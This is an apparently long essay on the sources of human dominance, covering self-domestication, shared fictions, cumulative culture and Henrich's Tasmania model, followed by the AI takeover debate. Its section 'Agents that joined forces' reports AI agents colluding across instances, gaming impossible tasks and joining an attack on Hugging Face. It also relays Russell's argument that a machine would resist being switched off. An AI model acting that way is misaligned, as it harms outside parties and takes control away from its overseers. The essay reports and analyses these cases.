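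Wrangham suggests that executions shaped humans much as breeders shape domestic animals. Once men could use language to plot together, they could kill a violent bully at little risk to themselves, and over thousands of generations this would have favoured calmer people. Modern humans do have smaller faces and lower brow ridges than earlier human species.

The comparison with foxes and bonobos has problems. Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to Canadian fur farms, where some animals already had traits such as white patches, so selection for tameness may not have produced them. Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) found that wild male bonobos behaved aggressively towards one another about three times as often as male chimpanzees did, which complicates Hare and Wrangham's view that bonobos domesticated themselves. Chimpanzees are far more likely to kill, however, so selection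 may have reduced deadly violence without making bonobos gentle in everyday life.

### Gods, money and strangers

A calm temperament lets strangers tolerate each other, but large groups also need a way to coordinate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari proposed in *Sapiens* (2011) that shared fictions provide it. He argued that from about 70,000 years ago, people could talk about things that exist only because many people believe in them, such as gods, nations, money and companies. Two strangers who believe in the same god can go on a crusade together, and two who accept the same currency can trade. In Harari's view, one human is hardly more impressive than one chimpanzee, and humans dominate because they can cooperate flexibly in thousands or millions.

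There is some evidence that shared beliefs have this effect. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) asked 591 people in eight communities, from Siberia to Vanuatu, to divide coins between people near them and distant strangers of the same religion. People who thought their god knew what they did and punished wrongdoing gave more to the strangers.

Anthropologists have objected to the word "fiction". In a review of *Sapiens*, C. R. Hallpike argued that a convention isn't a false belief. Money, laws and companies are agreements, and they can still work when people know they are human inventions. Someone who thinks banknotes are only paper can still buy bread with them. If Hallpike is right, large-scale cooperation depends less on imagination than on people following shared rules, which is close to Tomasello's account of norms.

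Critics have also objected to Harari's history. Kim Hill and colleagues (2011) studied 32 foraging societies and found that most people in a band were not close relatives, so cooperation beyond the family does not need states, coins or companies. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), pointed to settlements of thousands of people in Ukraine about 6,000 years ago that show no clear sign of rulers. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of past societies and concluded that gods who punish immorality usually appeared after societies had grown large, so religion may often have come too late to produce the large-scale cooperation Harari credits to it.

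Harari dates the ability to share fictions to 70,000 years ago, some 65,000 years before the first states. As with intelligence, something else must have developed in between.

### Cooperation without invention

Ants can cooperate in larger numbers than most human societies have. Tatiana Giraud, Jes Pedersen and Laurent Keller (2002) described a supercolony of Argentine ants that stretches 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe. It contains billions of workers, and ants from opposite ends accept each other as nestmates. Other ants farm fungus for food, a practice that Ted Schultz and colleagues (2024) estimated began about 66 million years ago; humans began farming about 12,000 years ago.

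In all that time their farming has changed only as fast as natural selection could change it. An ant that happened on a better way to tend the fungus could not explain it to the others. In Kremer's model of population and invention, the constant *c* is close to zero for ants, so a billion more ants would add no inventions. Harari partly accepts this, since he says ants cooperate in large numbers but rigidly. His account therefore depends on flexibility as much as on scale, and flexibility requires some intelligence.

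Human cooperation passes the difference test more easily than most of the capacities discussed so far. Chimpanzees work with partners they know, and some neighbouring groups of wild bonobos groom each other and share food, but no other ape has anything like a market or a postal service. Cooperation also passes the removal test. If people stopped cooperating with everyone outside their families, then however clever they were, cities would run out of food within weeks.

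The crucial social skills are harder to date. Herrmann and colleagues think they had probably not yet appeared in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, but all living people have them, so they are much older than farming. Over the last 12,000 years, people have developed more arrangements for cooperating, such as written contracts, courts and insurance, which they learn from earlier generations.

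### Agents that joined forces

In July 2026, some AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) began cooperating when they were supposed to work alone. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

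Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they shared an interest in getting a passing score some other way. To divide the work, one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. The agents agreed on signals for pausing, vetoing and stopping joint work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. According to METR, they reached some milestones that none of them could have reached alone.

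Judged by the outward signs Tomasello uses, this looks like a joint goal with roles and the beginnings of norms. But the agents had learned from a huge amount of human writing about teamwork, and their behaviour doesn't show whether they shared a goal or each pursued its own score with help. They also had an easier problem than human strangers do, because nothing in METR's account suggests that one agent's success lowered another's score. The details are less certain than the totals, because METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable.

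Results from controlled studies are more mixed. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, yet groups of 24 to 200 agents settled on a single name. A shared name is a simple convention, and no agent had to give anything up to agree on one.

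Models do worse when cooperating requires a sacrifice. In an experiment by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado (2025), each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the game doubled and divided equally. With four players, each contribution returns 50 points to every player, so the group gains but the giver loses 50. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, did so 20% of the time. Reasoning makes it easier to see that a player who keeps the points ends a single round with more, whatever the others do. Among people, norms and reputations exist partly to make keeping everything for oneself less rewarding.

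Agents that share a goal can still get in each other's way. Arpandeep Khatua and colleagues (2026) had pairs of coding agents work on the same program, with each agent adding a different feature. On average, the pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that added both features. The paired agents could message each other freely, but they broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

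Khatua's agents ran on older models than those in the July incident, which may explain some of the contrast. The two situations also differ in how much failure they allow. A program with two features fails if either partner fails, as in a two-player stag hunt. Among 700 agents, dozens could misunderstand their instructions or repeat each other's work without stopping the rest. Newcomers could also build on earlier work. One of the most active organisers began with a file of findings that an earlier agent had passed on.

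## Accumulated culture becomes the main rival, 2004 to 2026

For hundreds of thousands of years, humans have inherited knowledge from earlier generations and built on it. Some anthropologists think this explains human power better than anything a person can do alone. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) answered Pinker and other advocates of the cognitive niche by arguing that people depend on knowledge that nobody could have invented in a lifetime. They accepted that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but doubted that anyone is smart enough to work out alone how to survive in even one of the places where people live.

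Their main example is the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic, who needed bows that could kill caribou from a distance. In many parts of the world, people got enough power from a long stave of springy wood such as yew. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they made short bows with a double curve that stores extra energy. A short bow breaks easily on the side that stretches when the archer draws it, so the Inuit reinforced that side with a web of sinew. They lashed the sinew on rather than glued it, probably because they had no glue that would hold in the damp cold. They also needed seal-fat lamps, snow houses, several layers of footwear and a way to find the breathing holes of seals under snow.

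People can develop such things gradually. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He fastened a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and these turned out to work. Further small changes over 50 years produced the modern kayak keel. Reimer had some idea of what a rudder does, so reasoning played a part, but so did a foreign design and a lucky accident.

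In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich say that until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of some animals with no culture and limited minds. They think the advantage of culture is speed. The hunters improved their keel in two generations, too short a time for natural selection to improve a termite mound noticeably.

### Explorers without local knowledge

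Stranded explorers provide a version of the removal test, because they keep their intelligence but lack the local people's knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships and three years' food to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", and Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit have raised children in the region for at least 700 years.

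The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to sew skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and his crew survived.

The comparison is imperfect because Amundsen had six companions, whereas Franklin's expedition had more than a hundred men to feed in a place where Inuit lived in small groups. Even with Netsilik skills, Franklin's men might have needed to split up to find enough to eat. They may also have had lead poisoning from their tinned food.

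The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered that these things had existed but could not make them, so they went without caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.

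In the formula *P* = *A* × *K*, individual ability *A* stayed the same while shared knowledge *K* fell, so power *P* fell too. The epidemic may explain part of the population decline, but not why the survivors failed to reinvent the kayak. Their failure shows that intelligence can't quickly replace lost knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge is useful without intelligence. Amundsen learned to live in the Arctic in two winters, and no chimpanzee could have learned that from his teachers.

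### Why copying alone adds nothing

Supporters of the cognitive niche also value learning from others, mainly because once one person works something out, everyone else can learn it with almost no effort. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that this argument is incomplete.

Suppose an animal gains 10 from behaving in the right way for current conditions, but loses 3 working out what that is. An animal that learns for itself then gains 7 overall. The first animal to copy gains nearly 10, so copying spreads. But conditions change, and as copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers whose information is out of date. Once only 70% of copiers behave in the right way, their average gain is also 7. Copying then stops spreading, and the animals are on average exactly as well off as before any of them copied.

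Copying helps a population only if it also makes useful knowledge easier to produce. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways it can do this. People can work out easy things themselves and copy only what is hard. They can also make small improvements to an inherited design, which is easier than inventing one. A small random change to a fairly good bow has an almost even chance of making it better. Finally, they can copy whoever does best. A boy who copies the thickness, taper and sinew of his uncle's bow gets a better bow even if only the sinew matters and neither of them knows it.

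### The Tasmania model

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) asked what happens when there are few skilled people to copy. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland used nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Henrich assumed that Tasmanians were as able as anyone else and looked for an explanation in the size of their population.

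In his model, *N* people learn a skill by trying to copy the best practitioner of the previous generation. Most of them do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better, through luck or a good idea. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by α, and β measures how widely the results spread.

Henrich described the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. Its average is 0.577β above its most common value, and the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the group's average. The average copy of that best person is therefore α − 0.577β below the original. Subtracting this loss from the head start gives the change in average skill per generation:

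Δ*z̄* = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill is stable when this equals zero. The number of learners needed to keep it is

*N** = e^(α/β − 0.577).

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed to maintain a skill by about 2.7. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given skill. He started from about 4,000 people, assumed that men and women learned different skills, and left out children. For the lower figure, he also left out older people. With 800 learners, a skill of difficulty 7 slowly improves and one of difficulty 8 declines, so people lose their hardest skills and keep or improve simpler ones. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

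In the model, a wide spread of results helps. If everyone made the same mistakes, nobody would surpass the best practitioner, and a larger population would be no advantage.

Henrich also tested the idea that Tasmanians didn't need more tools in their climate. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder place and made bows, nets, sewn clothing and bark canoes. One of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. These foragers were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with people to the north.

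### Does a larger population keep more skills?

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected both the model and its application to Tasmania. They objected to the model mainly because people don't all copy the best practitioner. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. When Vaesen simulated learners who copied only a parent or the most common behaviour, larger populations did not keep more skill.

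In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues said that people typically learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is clearly better. Henrich's 2004 paper had already included a mixture. If learners copy the best person in a share *p* of cases and their parents in the rest, then

Δ*z̄* = *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)].

Skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed stays the same unless *p* is zero. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the equation assumes that children copy their parents without any average loss. If they lose as much skill as those who copy the best person, the requirement becomes

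*N** = e^((α/β − 0.577)/*p*).

For a skill with a difficulty of 7, the population needed to keep it rises from 616 to about 379,000 when half the learners copy their parents, so no foraging society could keep it. If many learners copy their parents, the model therefore holds only if parents pass on their skills quite accurately.

Vaesen and colleagues' case against the Tasmanian example is stronger. They say bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. Henrich had also listed fishing among the losses, but he acknowledged a rival theory that the old fish bones came from seals' stomachs. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that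 little in the theory depends on it.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd ran a broader test in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), comparing fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies at about the time of early contact with Europeans. They counted the kinds of tool and their working parts. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited crab trap as 16. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Tikopia had 1,500 people and 22 kinds.

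*Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes that the data from Oceania and Tasmania support Henrich's model at all. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, such as how risky the food supply was. Only two supported an effect of population, Kline and Boyd's and one on 40 farming and herding societies. The second, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% in the tools' total number of parts.

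Most of the negative results come from continents, where people can learn from neighbouring groups. Henrich and colleagues object that researchers counted the people in each group when they should have counted the people who share knowledge. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless someone measures contact between groups. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* describes the evidence as conflicting, with some suggestion that the effect of population size is more reliable among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

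Experiments conflict too. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 people make arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping the complicated designs. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports that paper planes flew further over successive generations when each person had one predecessor to learn from, but not when they had two or four, perhaps because people could not remember so many designs. People working alone improved their planes about as much as those with one predecessor, so paper planes may be too easy to test a theory about skills that nobody could develop alone.

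The disagreement is mostly about how many people it takes to keep a skill. Even if population size matters little, the Polar Inuit needed other people's knowledge to start making kayaks again.

### Words, teaching and needless steps

Language probably conveys a wider range of accumulated knowledge than any other means, because people can use it to teach things that learners cannot see. A grandmother can describe the plants her family ate in a drought 50 years ago, or warn about a snake that nobody has seen this year. An ape that learns only by watching has to be present when something happens to learn from it.

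Thomas Morgan and colleagues (2015) tested how much language helps people learn to strike sharp flakes from stone, as human ancestors did more than two million years ago. The 184 participants learned the skill and passed it on from one to the next. Some saw only the finished flakes, some watched a toolmaker, and some were taught with gestures or speech. Watching was hardly better than studying the flakes. Teaching helped, and spoken teaching helped most. But the participants had learned through language all their lives, so ancestors without it may have been better at learning by watching.

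Boyd and colleagues think children rely more on observation in small societies, where older people often discourage their questions and rarely explain why they do things. In experiments, an adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary steps. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. The chimpanzees get the reward more efficiently, but copying everything is safer when the purpose of a step is hidden.

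Fijian women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. The taboos cover species that can carry dangerous toxins, but women give different reasons for them. A woman who kept only the rules she could justify might eat a toxic fish. Following customs without knowing why they work also preserves harmful ones, such as bleeding patients.

Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested directly for cumulative culture. They gave a box with three stages to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four. Each stage required solving the previous one and gave a better reward. The participants had to slide a door, then press a button to slide it further, then turn a dial to slide it further still. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it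 within two and a half hours.

The children showed each other what to do, told each other which part to press, copied each other and shared their stickers. Children who received more of this help tended to get further. Dean and colleagues saw no teaching or voluntary sharing among the chimpanzees or monkeys. Because the same children did all these things, the experiment can't show which mattered most. As in other comparisons between children and apes, upbringing may also explain part of the gap.

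### A wheel that got faster

If people can improve a tool without understanding it, accumulated culture needs less individual intelligence than Pinker supposed. Derex, Boyd and colleagues (2019) tested this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. Participants could slide a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. Moving the weights towards the centre makes the wheel easier to turn, while placing them unevenly can give it a better start.

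Each participant had five attempts to make the wheel faster and then passed their last two designs, with their speeds, to the next person. By the fifth person in a chain, the wheels were considerably faster. But the last people in a chain were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would go faster.

In other chains, participants could also write an explanation for the next person, but their wheels did not improve more than the others. Most explanations were incomplete or wrong, and they narrowed what the next person tried. For instance, someone who inherited a theory about moving the weights inwards learned more about that effect and less about balance.

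François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) partly repeated the experiment and reported that understanding did increase as the wheels improved. They argued that reasoning about how objects work is important for technology. The wheel also tolerates random changes unusually well, since it rolls with almost any setting of its four adjustable weights, whereas few random changes to a jet engine would leave it running. Understanding probably matters more when trials are expensive, and even more when small changes to an existing design no longer help.

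Real toolmakers seem to fall in between. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) tested what Hadza foragers in Tanzania know about the bows they make and found that they understand some of the mechanics but not all. Partial understanding can save a bowmaker from trying every possible change, even if it would not have been enough to invent the bow.

### Bees, chimpanzees and open-ended culture

In 2011 Boyd and colleagues wrote that there was no convincing case of other animals building up behaviour that individuals couldn't learn alone. Two experiments published in 2024 weakened that claim. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that opened only if they pushed a blue tab out of the way and then a red one. Bees given up to 24 days with the box failed to open it without help. The researchers trained a few bees by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Five of the 15 bees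 that then foraged beside a trained bee learned to open the box without ever receiving the extra reward.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar test on 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and close the drawer. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and after another three months, 14 others had learned the skill.

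Both experiments show that animals can learn from others what they fail to invent. But humans had designed the solutions and taught them to the first animals, so neither experiment shows animals building on one another's discoveries. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro (2017) found better evidence of that in homing pigeons. They had pairs fly the same journey repeatedly, and regularly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. Over five generations, the routes became more direct than those of pigeons that flew alone or kept the same partner.

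Some evidence from wild chimpanzees also resembles the human pattern. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared the tools of different populations with genetic traces of past migration between them. Populations linked by migration were more likely to share the most complicated techniques, which use several tools in sequence. Migrating females may therefore have spread these techniques.

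In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Marcus Feldman concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is special to humans. For example, a leafcutter ant queen takes a piece of her colony's fungus when she leaves to start a new colony. The ants have passed on and gradually changed their crop in this way for millions of years. Morgan and Feldman think human culture differs because there seems to be no limit to what it can include.

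The pigeons' improvement has a limit, because a route can't get any shorter once it is straight. Leafcutters can grow better fungus, but they can't turn from farming to metalwork. People who learned to fire clay for pots could later use furnaces to smelt copper, and then use the copper for tools, coins and wire.

Open-endedness is hard to test because no finite record can show that a process will never stop. Chimpanzee culture may look closed because researchers have watched it for only about 65 years. But the proposal fits the difference test better than the older claim that only humans accumulate knowledge, because it is compatible with the findings on bees, pigeons and ants.

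### What made culture possible

Explaining human power by culture leaves open why chimpanzees, which also learn from each other, did not become as powerful. Morgan and Feldman suggest the cause is that people can plan a long series of actions with smaller goals inside larger ones, such as fetching a pan to cook an egg to make breakfast. This ability is close to the memory for sequences that Lind and Jon-And propose. Tomasello would point to shared goals and attention, and Pinker to reasoning about causes.

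The human era may not trace back to a single ability. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, start from an ape ancestor that was already highly intelligent and depended moderately on tools it had learned from others to make. As humans came to rely more on culture, they evolved a longer childhood. A brain that can absorb knowledge becomes more useful as the stock of knowledge grows, and such a brain can add to the stock. After intelligence and culture have built on each other for hundreds of thousands of years, the question of which came first may have no clear answer.

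Boyd and Richerson had earlier suggested why so few species began to accumulate culture. An individual born with an ability to learn complicated skills gains nothing from it if nobody around has such skills. The ability therefore has to spread for some other reason first, perhaps because it also helps individuals understand rivals or partners.

Stone tools give a rough date for when culture began to accumulate. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the different procedures used to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years. For most of that time, the number stayed close to what apes or untrained people can manage. It rose well above that about 600,000 years ago, which suggests that knowledge was accumulating by then. The ability to accumulate culture is therefore probably about twice as old as *Homo sapiens*.

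An ability that old can't explain the timing of farming any better than general intelligence can, but accumulated knowledge can help because it was still growing. Farmers had to know when to sow and which seeds to keep, and engineers had to know how to cast iron and measure pressure. Culture therefore helps explain growth over the last 12,000 years rather than just renaming the problem, although climate probably also mattered.

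### Language models as a record of other people's knowledge

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans applied a similar view to AI. They argued that it is a mistake to treat a large language model as an intelligent agent that might soon surpass people. They compared it instead with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what others have learned. The price of wheat, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about it, but leaves out most of the detail. A language model summarises a huge amount of human writing in a loosely similar way.

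Gopnik, who studies how children learn, had tested this idea with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. They asked children, adults and several language models to choose something for drawing a circle when no compass was available. A ruler is a drawing tool like a compass but is little use for this task, whereas a teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the object that worked, and the models did so less often. OpenAI and other developers have since replaced those models, so the experiment is weak evidence about current ones.

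The comparison with libraries explains where a model's knowledge comes from better than it explains what a model can do. A library can't plan and divide up work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, or solve an open problem in mathematics. Calling a system a cultural technology doesn't imply that its abilities are modest. If Boyd and colleagues are right, most of what makes a person capable is inherited knowledge too, and a system that has absorbed more of it than anyone could read starts with a considerable advantage.

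In *Machine culture* (2023), Levin Brinkmann, Henrich and 13 colleagues argued that machines now affect how new ideas arise, how they spread and which survive. Recommendation systems influence what people see and copy, chatbots serve as teachers, and game-playing programs discover strategies that people then adopt. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players made better and more original moves after programs had surpassed the best humans.

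Mohammad Atari, Henrich and colleagues (2023) studied whose culture the models pass on by giving an OpenAI model questions from an international survey of values. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. In Henrich's Tasmania model, skill can grow because learners' results vary. If millions of people learn from a few similar systems, some of that variety may disappear, even if each person learns more.

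### Accumulation among machines

Recent experiments have tested whether machines can build on each other's work without people in between. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a computer program. Other software scores each version, stores the best ones and gives some of them back to the models to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had derived from a 1969 discovery. The improvements accumulated in the stored programs while the models stayed the same, much as people improved kayaks without any change in their brains.

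Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own software. Their Darwin Gödel Machine kept an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, and could build on any of them. Its success rate on a set of programming exercises rose from 14% to 31%. A version that could build only on its latest self did much worse on another set of coding problems, probably because a change that doesn't help at first can lead to one that does. Zhaotian Weng and colleagues (2026) then let a group of such agents share what they had learned. Their system reached 88% on the same type of exercise, compared with 68% for the best earlier self-improving system they tested.

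Passing information on does not always improve it. Jérémy Perez and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite a text one after another, as in the game of telephone. The texts drifted towards a particular length, tone and difficulty, especially when the instructions were loose. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one, and found that later models lost the rarer patterns in human writing and eventually produced nonsense.

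Henrich's formula helps explain the difference. Software can copy a stored program exactly, so α is close to zero and even a small group loses nothing. Training a new model on an old one's writing is lossy, more like learning a craft by watching. β may also be small for machines, because a thousand copies of one model are likely to try similar things and make similar mistakes. Adding copies would then help less than adding the same number of people with different experiences.

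The formula also assumes that learners can tell who is best. AlphaEvolve can do this because a computer can check a multiplication in a fraction of a second. Checking whether a medicine is safe or a new school method works takes years, even with a fast computer, because the effects on patients and children take that long to appear.

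## The AI debate over the human precedent, 2008 to 2025

Most people who warn that AI could displace humanity begin with intelligence, as Good and Vinge did. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributed human dominance to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which compounded as each generation built on earlier work. The Oxford Martin School's announcement of the book, also titled *Superintelligence* (2014), summarizes the argument. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines surpassed people in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

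The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is the product of human intelligence. In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, he defined the problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, opened *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the same idea. Their online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, has the heading "Humanity's Special Power".

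The argument these books share runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Beings much more intelligent than the dominant species would come to dominate it.
3. People will probably build machines much more intelligent than themselves.
4. Those machines would therefore probably dominate humans.

The conclusion follows only if "intelligent" means the same thing throughout the argument. For Russell, people are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, and perceiving, learning and inventing all contribute to that. This makes the first premise almost true by definition, because a species that gets its way whenever it conflicts with others is dominant. But it makes the third premise harder to establish, because a machine that proves theorems is more intelligent than humanity in Russell's sense only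 if it can also achieve its objectives in the world, with whatever tools, allies and knowledge that takes. If intelligence means only an individual's ability to solve new problems, the third premise is easier to defend, but the first becomes the historical claim that Tomasello, Boyd and Henrich dispute.

The second premise generalises from a single case. Chimpanzees are probably cleverer than baboons, yet they don't decide what happens to baboons. Perhaps humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not. A machine well beyond that threshold might then gain less than the comparison with gorillas suggests, though it might also cross another threshold.

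People are also in a better position than gorillas were because they are designing the machines, an advantage Bostrom describes as having the first move. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that chimpanzees can hardly understand human science or politics, whereas people already know a good deal about any future machine, such as that it will have to obey physics and work with finite resources. But understanding an opponent in outline is often not enough to win. Someone who learns the rules of chess in an afternoon will still lose to a good program. Russell also doubts that people could simply switch such a machine off. He argues that almost any objective gives the machine a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

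Even if the first premise is wrong, the conclusion may still be right. If accumulated culture or cooperation made humans dominant, machines that surpassed people in that capacity could dominate them instead. The choice of capacity mainly affects which machines would be dangerous and how quickly they might become so. Most of the debate since 2008 has been about speed.

### Brains or growth rates

Takeoff, researchers' term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, might last days or decades. If it is slow, people could watch weaker systems go wrong and correct their methods before stronger ones arrive, but if it is fast, they might have no time to do so.

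Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain like a chimpanzee's, but only a few million more to produce the human brain, which is three to four times as large. Humans then transformed the planet. He saw no sign that the later steps had been harder than the earlier ones. He argued that an AI might cover the same range far faster because it could redesign itself, while people have never been able to redesign their brains.

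Hanson argued from growth rates. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 225,000 years while everyone foraged, the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth became some 250 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are too few to establish a pattern, and the foraging figure is an average over about two million years, with faster growth towards the end.

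Hanson therefore thought explosive growth was possible too. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether a single project could grow that fast alone. No single village kept farming to itself, and Britain could not keep industry to itself, because others traded with the leaders and copied them. In a 2014 comment quoted in Miles Brundage's review of Bostrom's book, Hanson described intelligence as a name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

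The evidence from primates counts somewhat against Hanson on this point, since species that are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Language models have given each side some support. Training them on more text with more computing power improved many skills at once, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, so no single project has moved far ahead of the rest of the world.

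### Chollet on the octopus and the genius

The software engineer François Chollet, who later created the series of tests that includes ARC-AGI-3, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued that most human problem-solving ability lies in civilisation (language, books, tools and other people) rather than in individual brains. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet inferred that a superhuman AI in a human body today would achieve little more than a clever person does. Otherwise, he wrote, people with very high IQs would already be solving the world's great problems.

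He also held that every mind is specialised for its own body and surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He thought science had always advanced at a roughly steady pace, and he expected civilisation to keep improving its machines, including AI, at that same pace.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He thought comparing AI with human geniuses was misleading because all human brains share nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination effectively. Complicated abilities therefore have to be nearly universal within a species, and Einstein's brain can't have contained much machinery that others lacked. An AI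 could differ from people far more than Einstein did. Observing the cleverest chimpanzee would likewise have been a poor way to predict what humans could do.

This is a good reply to the claim that geniuses mark a limit, but it does not show how much a better brain could achieve alone. Yudkowsky based his case for that partly on the game of Go. People developed Go strategy over many centuries and learn it from masters and records of old games. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself, without learning from any human games. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a machine could not do the same for scientific reasoning.

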